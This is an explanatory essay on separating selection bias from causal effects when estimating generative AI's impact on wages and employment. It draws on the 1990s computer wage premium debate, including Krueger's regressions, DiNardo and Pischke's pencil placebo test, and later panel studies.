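# Separating selection from causation in estimates of AI's effects on workers

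## Why comparing AI users with non-users can mislead

Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that writes text, code and other material on request. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have tried to measure generative AI's effects on workers' pay and jobs. The effect on any one worker is the difference between their pay or employment with AI and what it would have been without it. Comparing people who use AI with people who do not measures this effect only if the two groups would have fared the same without AI.

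Comparing the pay of AI users and non-users can mislead because high earners are more likely to use AI in the first place. In Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported a US survey from November 2025. Among workers earning under $50,000 a year, 15.9% had used AI in their jobs in the previous twelve months, compared with 66.3% of those earning over $200,000. College graduates were more than twice as likely to use it as everyone else. The difference in use between the lowest and highest income brackets probably arose because people who already earned more took up AI more often, not because AI moved workers from one bracket to the other.

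AI use differs among workers, firms and occupations for reasons that also affect their pay or employment. Economists call this selection. They argued over the same problem in the 1990s, when computer users turned out to earn more than other workers.

### Two potential outcomes

Statisticians state the problem precisely by giving every worker two potential outcomes. Y1 is a worker's hourly pay in a given month if they use AI, and Y0 is the same worker's hourly pay in that month if they don't. The causal effect of AI on that worker is Y1 − Y0. Only one of these outcomes happens, so researchers have to estimate the other, called the counterfactual, from other people or other periods.

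Users show their Y1 and non-users show their Y0, so a comparison of averages gives

observed gap = average Y1 of users − average Y0 of non-users

Now subtract and add the same quantity, the average Y0 of users, which is what users would have earned without AI:

observed gap = (average Y1 of users − average Y0 of users) + (average Y0 of users − average Y0 of non-users)

The first bracket is the causal effect on users. The second is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if nobody had AI. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any data.

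Suppose AI users would earn an average of $40 an hour without AI, non-users earn $36, and AI adds $0.40 to users' pay. An analyst who observes averages of $40.40 and $36 would report that AI users earn 12.2% more. But AI raised their pay by only 1%, and the other $4.00 of the $4.40 gap is selection bias. The two averages alone can't separate AI's effect from selection bias, because they would be the same if AI had no effect and users would have earned $4.40 more anyway, or if both groups would have earned the same without AI and AI caused the whole gap.

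Selection bias can also have the opposite sign to the effect. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with hospitals. In a 2005 US health survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had stayed in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and those who had not averaged 2.07. This comparison makes hospitals look harmful because sick people are more likely to go to hospital, and their poor initial health can hide any benefit of the treatment.

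Random assignment removes the bias, since a lottery gives both groups the same average Y0 apart from chance. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that without random assignment the bias can be arbitrarily large. The identity's first bracket is only the effect on people who chose to use AI. If they chose it because they expected to gain, non-users would probably gain less, and even a perfect estimate for users would overstate the average effect on the whole workforce.

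### How AI reaches some workers and not others

Even within the same job, more able workers tend to pick up new tools. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked American workers which of their occupation's main tasks they did with AI. No task had an adoption rate above 70%, and in most occupations fewer than half of workers used AI at all, which leaves a lot of room for personal choice. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) linked a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to government registers. Before ChatGPT existed, users had earned slightly more than non-users in the same occupation, although they were younger and less experienced. With age, experience, wealth and sex held constant, the link between earlier earnings and use was nearly four times as strong. This selection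 usually biases estimates of AI's effect on pay upward. Users' youth has the opposite effect, so a raw comparison can understate how much more able they are for their age.

Selection also occurs among firms, because successful ones tend to adopt AI first. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched payments to AI vendors with workforce records for 21,559 US firms. In the year before adoption, the median adopter's headcount grew 6.0%, against 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Adopters also paid an average salary of about $110,000, against $94,000, and 34% of them had venture-capital backing, against 9.5%. The growth comparison is inexact because the researchers measured never-adopters in December 2024 and adopters just before each one's start date, but the gap is wide. Comparing the two groups after adoption therefore attributes to AI some growth and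 higher pay that predated it, which biases estimates of its effects on employment and pay upward.

Causation can also run backwards. Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, notes that labour shortages and rising wages lead firms to invest in AI. A firm that buys AI because it cannot find staff will have rising wages and slow hiring that AI did not cause. Comparing such firms with non-users biases the estimated effect of AI upward for pay and downward for employment.

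AI tools came first to well-paid work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that occupations with more AI tools available to them also had higher pay and more schooling. Bick and colleagues found that adoption was highest in management, business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services. Comparing users with non-users across occupations therefore partly compares programmers with care workers, which overstates AI's effect on pay. Measures of how exposed each job is to AI can have a similar flaw when they are built from chat logs. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that reweighting the logs to match the actual workforce shrank estimates by 42 to 93%.

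Exposed occupations, meaning those whose tasks AI could do or assist, differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. A research review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists several: how far employers over-hired during the pandemic, whether people can work remotely, and how much the occupation depends on tariffs or immigrant labour. The direction of bias depends on the outcome being measured. Exposed workers' greater schooling makes AI's effect on pay look better than it is. Pandemic over-hiring makes its effect on jobs look worse, because employers who hired too many office workers in 2021 would have cut back in 2023 even without chatbots. The review also cites a study of job postings, which found that the decline in exposed occupations began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and fitted the rise in interest rates better than it fitted the release.

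### Methods for removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to compare users with non-users who resemble them. If users average one more year of schooling, and a year of schooling is worth $2.50 an hour, then comparing people with equal schooling removes $2.50 of the $4.00 bias in the worked example. The estimate falls from $4.40 to $1.90, still almost five times the true effect. The remaining $1.50 of bias might come from drive or talent, which no survey records. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. It equals the difference in the missing trait between users and non-users, multiplied by what the trait is worth in pay. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, the estimated link between the availability of AI tools and the adoption of AI agents fell by about a fifth when the analysis included wages and education.

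Fixed effects deal with traits that nobody measures, as long as they do not change. The method compares each worker or firm with itself over time, so a talent that is worth $1.50 an hour in both years drops out. Something else usually changes in the meantime, though. Prices rise, and so do wages. Difference-in-differences removes these common changes by subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change. Continuing the example:

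| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $38.00 | $40.40 | +$2.40 |
| Non-users | $34.00 | $36.00 | +$2.00 |

The difference between the changes is $0.40, which is the right answer because users' pay would also have risen by $2.00 without AI. This is the method's central assumption, which economists call parallel trends. If users' pay would have risen by $2.30 anyway, AI caused $0.10 of the difference and selection the other $0.30. The estimate also depends on whether the analyst assumes equal growth in dollars or in percentages. Non-users' pay grew 5.9%, and the same growth would have raised users' pay to about $40.24, so an analyst who works in percentages finds an effect of $0.16 from the same four numbers.

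Researchers cannot test parallel trends directly, since the assumption is about what would have happened without AI. They can look for a pre-trend, a divergence between the groups that began before the technology arrived, as in the headcounts that Kharazian and colleagues tracked. Finding no pre-trend supports the assumption but does not prove it. A worker may start using AI in the same month they move to a better project, and the raise that follows the move will look like an effect of AI. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022), a theoretical paper, shows that when people's choice to adopt depends on shocks that vary over time, parallel trends holds only if pay or employment evolves in quite restricted ways.

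A placebo test runs the same analysis on something that should have no effect. In the table, users already earned 11.8% more than non-users before AI existed. An analyst who compares the two groups in that earlier year will find a large "AI premium" that AI could not have caused, and should then distrust the 12.2% premium from the later year. Real data show a similar pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that Danish chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and other users about 4% more. Both premiums existed in full before ChatGPT.

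An instrument is something that changes who gets AI but affects outcomes in no other way. Suppose a software supplier happens to bundle an AI assistant into its contracts in one region. Sixty percent of workers there use AI, against 20% elsewhere, and average pay is 16 cents higher. If the contracts affect pay only through AI, the 40 extra users in every 100 workers caused the 16-cent difference, so the effect per extra user is $0.16 ÷ 0.40, or $0.40.

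Instruments usually fail the condition that they affect outcomes only through AI. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) matched each European firm in their sample with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate as the instrument. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4%. The design is attractive because European managers do not control what American firms do. But a surge in demand for pharmaceuticals, for example, could raise both AI use in America and output per worker in Europe, and the matching would not account for it. The survey question also covered big data analytics, and the data start in 2019, so the 4% is not an estimate of the effect of chatbots.

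All of these comparisons miss any effect that AI has on users and non-users alike, because it cancels when the analyst subtracts one group from the other. Suppose AI also lowers everyone's pay by $1.00, because employers need fewer hours of the work it does. Users now earn $39.40 and non-users $35.00. The gap is still $4.40, and the difference-in-differences estimate is still $0.40. Yet users are 60 cents worse off than they would have been without AI, and non-users are a dollar worse off. Economists call this the missing intercept problem, after the regression term for the level common to everyone.

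Humlum and Vestergaard discuss how AI's effects on non-users could distort their results. An adopting firm might grow by poaching staff from competitors. If it goes from 100 workers to 110 while its rival drops from 100 to 90, the comparison shows a difference of 20 jobs even though total employment has not changed. Firms that do not use AI yet might also hold back hiring because they expect to adopt it, which would push the measured difference towards zero. Among the Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. The study's argument that spillovers onto pay and jobs were small rests partly on an economic model in which adopters affect others only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes.

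### Task speed, pay, firm employment and the wider economy

Much confusion about AI's effects comes from treating four different outcomes as one. The easiest to measure is speed on a task. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports workers' estimates of how many more hours they would have needed without AI. Among those who had used it at work in the past week, 31% said one to two hours, 30% said three or more, and 10% said AI saved them no time. These answers are guesses, because workers can't observe how long the same work would have taken them without AI. Experiments measure speed much better, but Alex Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that they tend to use narrow, well-defined tasks and often train the participants, while ordinary workers decide for themselves when and how to use AI.

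A worker's pay may rise less than their productivity, because employers set pay and may keep the gain. In the 2025 version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of 3% and found that little of this reached wages. If a worker becomes 3% more productive and the employer passes on a third of that, pay rises by 1%, the effect in the worked example. Pay could also stay the same, either because the worker accepts the same wage for easier work or because the employer fills the saved time with other tasks. In the Danish study, 85% of users said they spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks.

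Employment at a firm can rise or fall even when AI makes the firm more productive. A firm that needs fewer hours for each order may cut staff, or it may lower its price, win more orders and hire. Aldasoro and colleagues found higher productivity at adopting firms and no fall in their employment. This result does not show what happened to workers at competing firms, and effects on them are part of the fourth quantity, employment and output in the economy as a whole.

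Estimates for the whole economy have to include people who don't use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. Those firms were larger than average, so they accounted for 32% of employment. If two in five workers use a tool that saves each of them 3% of their hours, the workforce saves 1.2%, a figure that doesn't account for how the saved time is used. The four outcomes also take different amounts of time to appear. Time savings on a task can appear almost immediately, while Lee expects the effects that depend on firms redesigning jobs and workers learning new skills to come later.

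## The computer wage premium and the pencil test

In 1979, American college graduates earned 38% more than workers with only a high school education, and by 1989 they earned 55% more. The supply of skilled workers had also grown, which would normally lower their relative pay, so economists inferred that demand for skill had grown even faster. Some blamed foreign competition, which hurt less educated workers in several American industries. Others pointed to skill-biased technological change, meaning new technology that raises skilled workers' output more than other workers'.

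Computers were the obvious technology to suspect. The quality-adjusted price of a new microcomputer fell by about 28% a year between 1982 and 1988, and the share of workplaces with personal computers rose from under 10% in 1984 to over 35% in 1989. But this evidence was only circumstantial, because almost nobody had linked computer use to individual workers' pay. Theory couldn't settle the question either, since a computer can make a skilled worker more valuable or do part of that worker's job.

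The timing of the rise in American wage inequality doesn't closely match the spread of computers. In *Computers and the Wage Structure*, Handel notes that nearly half of the increase between 1979 and 1993 came between 1981 and 1983, during a deep recession and before most workplaces had personal computers. He also cites evidence that weaker unions and a falling real minimum wage did much to widen pay gaps in the 1980s.

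### Krueger's regression

In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Alan Krueger used data on individual workers to estimate that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar people who did not. He also estimated that the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education, the extra pay that goes with each additional year of schooling.

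The working-paper version, Krueger (1991), sets out the method in full. The Current Population Survey, a large monthly survey of American households, asked people in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they had "direct or hands on use" of a computer at work. The share who did rose from 24.6% to 37.4%. About 13,300 workers in each year also reported their pay, and for them Krueger estimated

ln Wᵢ = Xᵢβ + αCᵢ + εᵢ

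Here Wᵢ is worker i's hourly wage, Xᵢ contains characteristics such as schooling, experience, sex, race, region and union membership, and β contains their coefficients. Cᵢ is 1 if the worker uses a computer at work and 0 if not. The error term εᵢ covers everything else that affects pay, including talent and drive. Because the left side is a logarithm, a coefficient α of 0.188 means that computer users earn about 21% more than nonusers with the same characteristics.

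This α is the causal effect of computer use only if εᵢ is unrelated to Cᵢ. Otherwise it includes omitted-variable bias. Krueger's estimates fell with almost every characteristic he added:

| What the comparison holds constant | Premium, 1984 | Premium, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Schooling, experience and other personal characteristics | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| Also 8 broad occupations | 15.0% | 17.6% |
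| 44 narrower occupations instead of 8 | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Also 48 industries | 9.0% | 11.4% |

More than half of the raw gap disappears by the last row, which suggests that users differed from non-users in many ways that affect pay. Krueger drew the same inference and worried that traits missing from the survey might explain the rest. He was also unsure whether to hold occupation constant. Computer skills may get someone into a better-paid occupation, in which case comparing people within occupations removes part of the effect he wanted to measure. But leaving occupation out means the premium includes the effects on pay of other differences between, say, accountants and cleaners.

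The claim about education rests on the widening gap in computer use between college and high-school graduates. Between 1984 and 1989, computer use rose from 41.6% to 58.2% among college graduates and from 19.3% to 29.3% among high-school graduates, widening the gap from 22.3 to 28.9 percentage points. If computer use adds 0.170 to log pay in 1984 and 0.188 in 1989, the gap in use raised college graduates' average log pay relative to high-school graduates' by about 0.038 in 1984 and 0.054 in 1989. Dividing the increase by the four years of schooling that separate the groups gives 0.4 percentage points per year of schooling.

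Krueger's regressions give nearly the same answer. Without the computer dummy, the estimated return to a year of schooling rose from 7.6% to 8.6%, or by 1.02 percentage points. With the dummy it rose by only 0.64 points, so computers account for 37% of the increase. When Krueger let the computer premium vary with schooling, the share rose to 50%. All of these estimates depend on the premium being causal. If half of the premium were selection bias, computers would explain about half as much of the increase.

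### Krueger's checks for unobserved ability

Krueger knew that computer users might have earned more anyway, and he tried several ways of finding out.

Krueger first looked at people who used computers at home. If the premium came from a general trait of people who like computers, home users should earn it too. In 1989 the coefficient was 0.177 for using a computer at work and 0.070 for using one at home, and the premium for people who did both was only slightly larger than the sum of the two. He concluded that using a computer at work was what mattered for pay.

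Krueger then compared people within single occupations. Secretaries were the largest narrowly defined group, and the share who used computers rose from 46% to 77% in five years. Computer users earned 6% more than other secretaries in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. Premiums were similar or larger for managers, nurses and sales supervisors, but sales representatives who used computers earned slightly less than those who did not, a difference well within the margin of error. Krueger also telephoned temporary-employment agencies in four cities. Of the 83 that responded, 98% said employers would pay secretaries more for computer skills. The agencies put typical hourly pay at $12.77 for a secretary with these skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without them. Many agencies trained their temps on computers at their own expense, which suggests that employers valued the training.

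To measure ability directly, Krueger used High School and Beyond, a survey that followed people who were in their second or final year of high school in 1980 and recorded their test scores, grades and parents' education. He studied the 1984 pay of those who had not gone on to college. Computer users earned about 11% more than non-users, and this estimate barely changed when he controlled for the ability measures.

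Krueger's check using test scores offers limited reassurance. In his sample, higher scores went with slightly lower pay, so the scores can't have captured much of the ability that employers rewarded. Most of the workers had been in the labour market for only two to four years, and the survey asked whether they had ever used a computer on a job, which might not have been their current one.

Finally, he compared changes across 485 occupations between 1984 and 1989. If ΔW is the change in an occupation's average log wage and ΔC the change in the share of its workers who used computers, he found

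ΔW = 0.152 + 0.105 ΔC

In an occupation where computer use rose by 20 percentage points, wages grew about 2 percentage points more than in one where it did not change. Like other fixed-effects methods, comparing changes within occupations removes lasting differences in ability between them, as long as the mix of people in each one stays the same.

Krueger also thought the change in the premium over time counted against selection. If employers had given computers to their best workers first, later users would have been less exceptional and the premium should have fallen as computers spread. Instead it rose slightly. He called the analysis nonexperimental and the causal reading tentative, but still concluded that public training programmes might profitably teach computer skills, at least in the short run.

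The size of the premium is itself a reason for doubt. In 1989 the coefficient on computer use was 0.188 and the coefficient on a year of schooling was 0.075, so using a computer appeared to be worth two and a half years of school. Handel points out that in the standard theory of pay, the return to a skill reflects the cost of learning it, so learning to use a computer at work would have to cost as much as two years of schooling. That seems unlikely, since three-quarters of the secretaries who used computers used them for word processing.

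A shortage of trained people could lift the premium above the cost of training for a while, and Krueger thought that demand had grown at least as fast as supply. But the premium stayed at more than twice the return to a year of schooling from 1984 to 1993, while the share of workers using computers rose from 25% to 47%. A shortage seems unlikely to last that long when a temp agency can teach the skill before sending someone out to work.

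### The same regression with pencils

In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke ran Krueger's regression on tools that nobody suspects of having changed wages. They used three surveys of West German workers, from 1979, 1985/86 and 1991/92, each with slightly fewer than 30,000 respondents. The surveys covered computers and other tools people used at work, including calculators, telephones, pens and pencils, and hand tools such as hammers and screwdrivers. In the two earlier surveys, they could also work out who did their job mostly sitting down.

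DiNardo and Pischke first checked that computer use and wages followed similar patterns in Germany and the United States. Without a German computer premium, comparing computers with pencils in German data would have had little bearing on Krueger's result. After controls for schooling, experience, sex and similar characteristics, the German premium was 11% in 1979, 16% in 1985/86 and 17% in 1991/92. As in the United States, the premium was growing, and computer users were more often educated, white-collar and between 25 and 39 years old.

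Then they replaced the computer dummy with a dummy for each of the other tools, one at a time, keeping the same controls. The table gives the coefficients. Multiplied by 100, each is roughly the percentage difference in wages associated with using that tool.

| Tool used at work | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1979, within occupations | 1985/86, within occupations | 1991/92, within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
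| Computer | 0.112 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Calculator | 0.088 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Telephone | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| Pen or pencil | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Sitting down | 0.105 | 0.102 | – | 0.042 | 0.036 | – |
| Hand tools | −0.117 | −0.087 | −0.092 | – | – | – |

People who used a pencil earned 11 to 13% more than people who did not, and in 1979 this gap was larger than the one for computers. The gap was 12 to 14% for telephone users, 9 to 13% for calculator users and 10% for people who worked sitting down.

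Giving a bricklayer a pencil would not plausibly raise their pay by 12%. Pencils, telephones and chairs are common in offices, and office jobs usually pay more than manual ones, so the dummy variable for each item picks out people with better-paid jobs or with skills that the survey did not record. The same explanation fits hand tools, whose users earned about 10% less, presumably because they tend to have manual jobs and not because the tools lower their output.

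The last three columns compare people in the same detailed occupation, using 501 to 1,073 occupations depending on the year. Most of the premiums shrink to between a third and a half of their original size, so much of each one reflects the occupation rather than the tool. But differences of roughly 4 to 7% remain for most office tools, including pencils. Even among people with the same job title, those who write things down seem to have more skill or seniority than those who don't.

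Pencils suit this placebo test because almost every worker can use one. Employers have to pay extra only for scarce skills, so knowing how to use a pencil can't command a premium. Calculators and telephones are weaker placebos because they could plausibly raise a worker's output. Since the same method finds a 12% premium for pencils, the 17% premium it finds for computers is not good evidence that computers raise pay. DiNardo and Pischke doubt that an analyst could tell from the wage regressions alone if a research assistant had pulled the pencil variable by mistake instead of the computer variable.

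The pencil premium is also a test of the controls. The working-paper version, DiNardo and Pischke (1996), added school grades in mathematics and German, and the father's occupation, to the 1979 regression. The pencil premium, already adjusted for computer knowledge, fell only from 0.106 to 0.096. Krueger's computer premium had also remained after he added similar controls, and he took this as a sign that ability was not behind it. But the pencil premium almost certainly does come from unmeasured traits, and it survives the controls just as well, so they must miss much of what employers pay for.

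### Computer knowledge and computer use

If employers pay for computer skills, they should in theory pay everyone who has them, including people who don't use a computer in their current job. A programmer who could earn more elsewhere won't stay in a job that doesn't pay for the skill. The right variable in the regression would then be knowledge of computers, and computer use should add nothing once the regression controls for knowledge.

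The 1979 German survey asked workers which skills they had, so DiNardo and Pischke could separate knowing how to use a computer from using one at work. About 16% of workers said they had computer skills, and nearly two-thirds of them did not use a computer at work. In a wage regression that included both variables, the coefficient was 0.124 for knowledge and only 0.041 for use. Within detailed occupations, the coefficients fell to 0.056 for knowledge and 0.002 for use.

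The premium of about 14% for computer knowledge may not reflect the value of computer skills, because it also went to the one worker in ten who had those skills but used no computer. Employers had no reason to pay for computer skills in jobs without computers, so these workers must have been more productive in some other way. DiNardo and Pischke suggest that people who had taken the trouble to learn about computers by the late 1970s were more enterprising than most, and that employers were paying for enterprise. If so, enterprise could also explain the higher pay of those who did use computers. Adding computer knowledge to the regression did not remove the pencil premium, which was still 5% within occupations.

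Young Americans in the High School and Beyond survey showed the reverse pattern. Experience with software packages or programming earned workers no wage premium, while using a computer on the job earned them about 12%. DiNardo and Pischke attribute this to the workers' youth, since people two to four years out of school may not yet have found jobs that reward their skills. Their explanation is reasonable, but it limits what anyone can conclude from this sample, including about Krueger's own check.

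### Another reading of Krueger's evidence

DiNardo and Pischke argued that selection could also explain Krueger's other evidence. Krueger had reasoned that a premium caused by selection should have fallen as computers spread. DiNardo and Pischke replied that this assumes the best-paid workers got computers first, which often wasn't true in the 1970s, when specialists used mainframes and the managers above them did not. Personal computers then reached the managers. In Germany, the share of college graduates using a computer at work rose from 17% in 1979 to 68% in 1991/92, while among the least educated it rose only from 3% to 10%. If computers were moving towards the highest earners, the premium would have grown without any causal effect. In America, the pay gap between more and less skilled people was also widening for all kinds of skill, so the estimated premium would have grown if computer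 use partly measured skill.

Krueger's own results on what people did with their computers fit poorly with the causal reading. E-mail had the highest premium. Handel reports the published figures as 0.149 on top of the basic premium for e-mail, 0.079 for spreadsheets, and nothing extra for programming. E-mail is much easier to learn than programming, so if the premium rewarded skill, it should be larger for programming. Krueger acknowledged that the e-mail premium probably reflects its use by senior executives.

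DiNardo and Pischke also read the home-computer result differently. The home premium was more than a third of the work premium, although using a computer at home for games or letters should not raise pay. Owning a home computer may have meant only that a family could afford one. In High School and Beyond, people with a video recorder at home earned about 4% more, presumably because better-paid people were more likely to buy one.

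Krueger's occupation-level regression held up worst. DiNardo and Pischke repeated it for 460 occupations and got a coefficient of 0.095 on the growth in computer use, close to Krueger's 0.105. When they added the average schooling of each occupation's workers in 1984, the coefficient fell to −0.048, with a standard error of 0.038, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each additional year of schooling in 1984 went with 0.016 more growth in log wages over the next five years. With the same growth in computer use, wages would therefore have grown about 6 percentage points more in an occupation whose workers averaged 16 years of schooling than in one whose workers averaged 12.

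This is a weakness of fixed effects in general. Comparing an occupation with itself over time removes the influence of a stable trait only if the pay for that trait is also stable. Lawyers were about as educated in 1989 as in 1984, but education had come to pay more. Since computers spread fastest in educated occupations, Krueger's estimate of the computer effect included a rise in pay that educated people were getting anyway. Krueger could reply that computers may be the reason education came to pay more, in which case controlling for schooling removes some of the effect it was meant to isolate. The regression is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't independent evidence for either.

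The larger of Krueger's estimates, in which computers explain half of the rise in the return to education, depends on the premium being bigger for educated workers. In the American data for 1989, the premium rose with schooling, from about 0.16 for someone with 12 years to 0.21 for someone with 16. In the German data for 1991/92, it fell from 0.19 to 0.08. DiNardo and Pischke found this hard to reconcile with the idea that computers help educated workers most, because schools and computers were not very different in the two countries. Germany's more regulated pay might have hidden the pattern, but it should then have shrunk the overall computer premium too, and it didn't.

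### What the pencil test does not prove

The pencil test leaves open whether computers raised their users' pay. The causal effect of pencils on pay is close to zero, so almost all of the pencil premium is selection bias. Nobody knows how much of the computer premium is selection bias and how much is causal. The 4-point difference between the computer premium of 17% and the pencil premium of 13% can't be treated as the causal effect of computers, because the two tools had different users. In 1991/92 about 66% of German workers used pencils and 35% used computers. DiNardo and Pischke say that some of the computer premium may be a real return to computers.

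Some of the evidence favours Krueger. When the German regressions included all the tools at once, computers had the largest coefficient in both later surveys, 0.105 and 0.126, while the coefficient on pencils fell to 0.030 and 0.036. DiNardo and Pischke reply that every tool is an imperfect sign of a worker's skill, and some are better signs than others. This is possible, but almost any ranking of the tools would fit their account.

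The American data are more of a problem for DiNardo and Pischke. When they added calculators to Krueger's High School and Beyond regression, the premium was about 2%, a fifth of the 11% for computers. If the computer dummy only identified office workers, calculators should have had nearly as large a premium. As possible explanations, they suggest that Germany and America may differ and that their German workers were much older than this American sample.

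Handel used a January 1991 supplement to the Current Population Survey, which asked American workers of all ages about eight tasks, including reading letters, using manuals, doing arithmetic and using a computer. People who did one of these tasks every day earned roughly 21% more than people who never did it, and the premium for computers was towards the upper end but not exceptional. When Handel put all eight tasks in one regression with detailed controls for occupation, industry and training, the premium for any computer use fell from 0.215 to 0.066, which is below Krueger's range and less than the value of a year of school. None of these tasks is as clean a placebo as using a pencil, since reading a manual, for example, takes some skill. About a fifth of the answers were missing.

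Many economists nevertheless thought the pencil result came close to refuting a causal computer premium. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, writes that research on computers and pay effectively stopped after it. She repeated the German regression with the 1998/99 survey, again including all the tools together, and found a coefficient of 0.146 for computers and 0.003 for pencils. By then 92% of workers used a pencil, and pencils had become more typical of mechanics and nurses than of office staff. Computer users may still have been more able than other workers, so her result does not show that the computer premium is causal, but it does show that a placebo can stop detecting bias when the people who use it change. Studies that followed French and British workers as they started using computers disagreed with each other and did not settle whether the premium is causal.

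Computers could also have changed wages without any premium for using one, an argument Spitz-Oener attributes to Kevin Lang. If computers make engineers more valuable, competition between employers raises the pay of all engineers, including those who don't use computers, and a comparison of users with non-users shows no premium. This is a version of the missing intercept problem. Krueger, David Autor and Lawrence Katz later studied employers' overall demand for educated workers. According to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, they concluded that computers may explain 30 to 50% of the extra growth in that demand since 1970. The pencil test can't rule out this effect, because it could have occurred even if no individual user earned a premium.

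## How later studies tested the computer wage premium

DiNardo and Pischke cast doubt on Krueger's estimate of 10 to 15% but didn't offer another. To estimate the premium themselves, other economists had to account for differences between computer users and other workers that surveys don't record. Most compared computer users with themselves at an earlier date, with an identical twin, or with coworkers.

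### Following the same workers

A survey that follows the same people over time allows a fixed-effects comparison. If computers raise pay, a worker's wage should rise around the time they start using one, however talented they are.

*New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1999) found that French computer users earned 15 to 20% more than non-users, but that they had already earned more before they had computers, and the return to using one was only 2%. An earlier draft, which DiNardo and Pischke discuss, had put the premium at 7% when comparing different people at one moment and at less than 1% with fixed effects.

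Bell (1996), in *Skill-Biased Technical Change and Wages*, got a very different answer for Britain. He used a survey that follows everyone born in Great Britain in one week of March 1958. It recorded their pay in 1981, at age 23, and in 1991, when it also asked whether they used a computer at work. In 1991, computer users earned about 21% more than people with similar schooling in similar industries and workplaces. When Bell compared the growth in each person's pay since 1981, users had still pulled ahead by about 16%.

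Some of the computer wage premium could reflect moves to better firms, so Bell also looked at the 990 people who worked for the same firm in both years. Their premium was 0.077 in the cross-section and 0.047 when he compared each person's wages across the two years. He concluded that lasting differences between workers or firms could explain at most 40% of the cross-section premium. DiNardo and Pischke, citing an earlier version, say about two thirds of the premium survived. But the standard error on the 0.047 is 0.022, so selection might account for almost all of the premium in this group, or for none of it.

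Bell's data also allowed him to address two of the criticisms of Krueger's checks. Everyone in his survey had taken reading and mathematics tests at 16, and unlike the scores in Krueger's sample, these predicted higher pay later. Controlling for them lowered the computer premium only from 0.183 to 0.156. Pay in the British survey was also linked more to computer use than to computer knowledge, the opposite of what the 1979 German survey had found. People who could use a computer but didn't use one at work earned no premium.

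The same method found almost nothing in France and most of the premium in Britain. One possible reason is the flaw in Krueger's occupation-level regression, where the pay for skill had changed between the two years. If computer users had some trait that added 10% to pay in 1981 and 15% in 1991, the extra 5% would look like an effect of computers. British pay gaps widened in the 1980s and French ones didn't, and Spitz-Oener, following DiNardo and Pischke, thinks this may explain why the two studies disagree.

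Because everyone in the British sample was the same age, Bell also couldn't separate the effect of computers from the ordinary tendency of skilled people's pay to rise faster between 23 and 33. A trainee accountant and a van driver may earn similar wages at 23, but ten years later the accountant earns far more and also uses a computer at work.

Neither survey had asked about computer use in the earlier years, so the researchers in both studies had to infer it. Entorf and colleagues relied on workers' memories of when they had started. Bell assumed that nobody in his sample used a computer in 1981, or at least that nobody earned more for it. If a worker already used a computer in the first year but was counted as a non-user, the data show a later start that never happened and so brought no raise. Such errors usually pull the estimate towards zero. In a 1997 version of the French study, Entorf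 and colleagues allowed for them and still found that the return could not exceed 4%.

Bell also tested his assumption. About 15% of his sample said they had been at least as good with computers in 1981 as in 1991, and these people earned no more than others in 1981. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on people's memory of their skills ten years earlier.

Spitz-Oener raises another objection, which applies more to the French result than the British one. Fixed-effects estimates rely on people who start or stop using a computer, and employers rarely cut pay. If starting brings a 4% raise and stopping brings no cut, a sample with equal numbers of starters and stoppers gives an estimate of 2%, half the true effect. This bias could make a small return look smaller, but it would not turn a 15% return into 2%.

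### Future computer use as a placebo

A computer that a worker won't have for several years can't affect their pay today, so if future computer users already earn more, something else is responsible.

Bell ran this test by regressing pay in 1981 on computer use in 1991. Future users earned about 13% more at age 23, but nearly all the gap disappeared when he controlled for schooling, test scores, industry and similar characteristics, leaving a coefficient of roughly 0.02. He then allowed for the possibility that employers paid more for ability in 1991 than in 1981. The coefficients on the test scores had risen by half, from 0.004 to 0.006, so he raised the computer coefficient by half as well, from 0.024 to 0.036. The actual premium in 1991 was 0.112, about three times as large.

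Anger and Schwarze (2002), in *Does Future PC Use Determine Our Wages Today?*, ran the same test on German panel data from 1985 to 1999 and found that workers who would later use computers already earned significantly more, even with the usual controls. The premium also became much smaller, or statistically insignificant, when they followed workers over time. They concluded that it reflected differences between workers rather than an effect of computer use.

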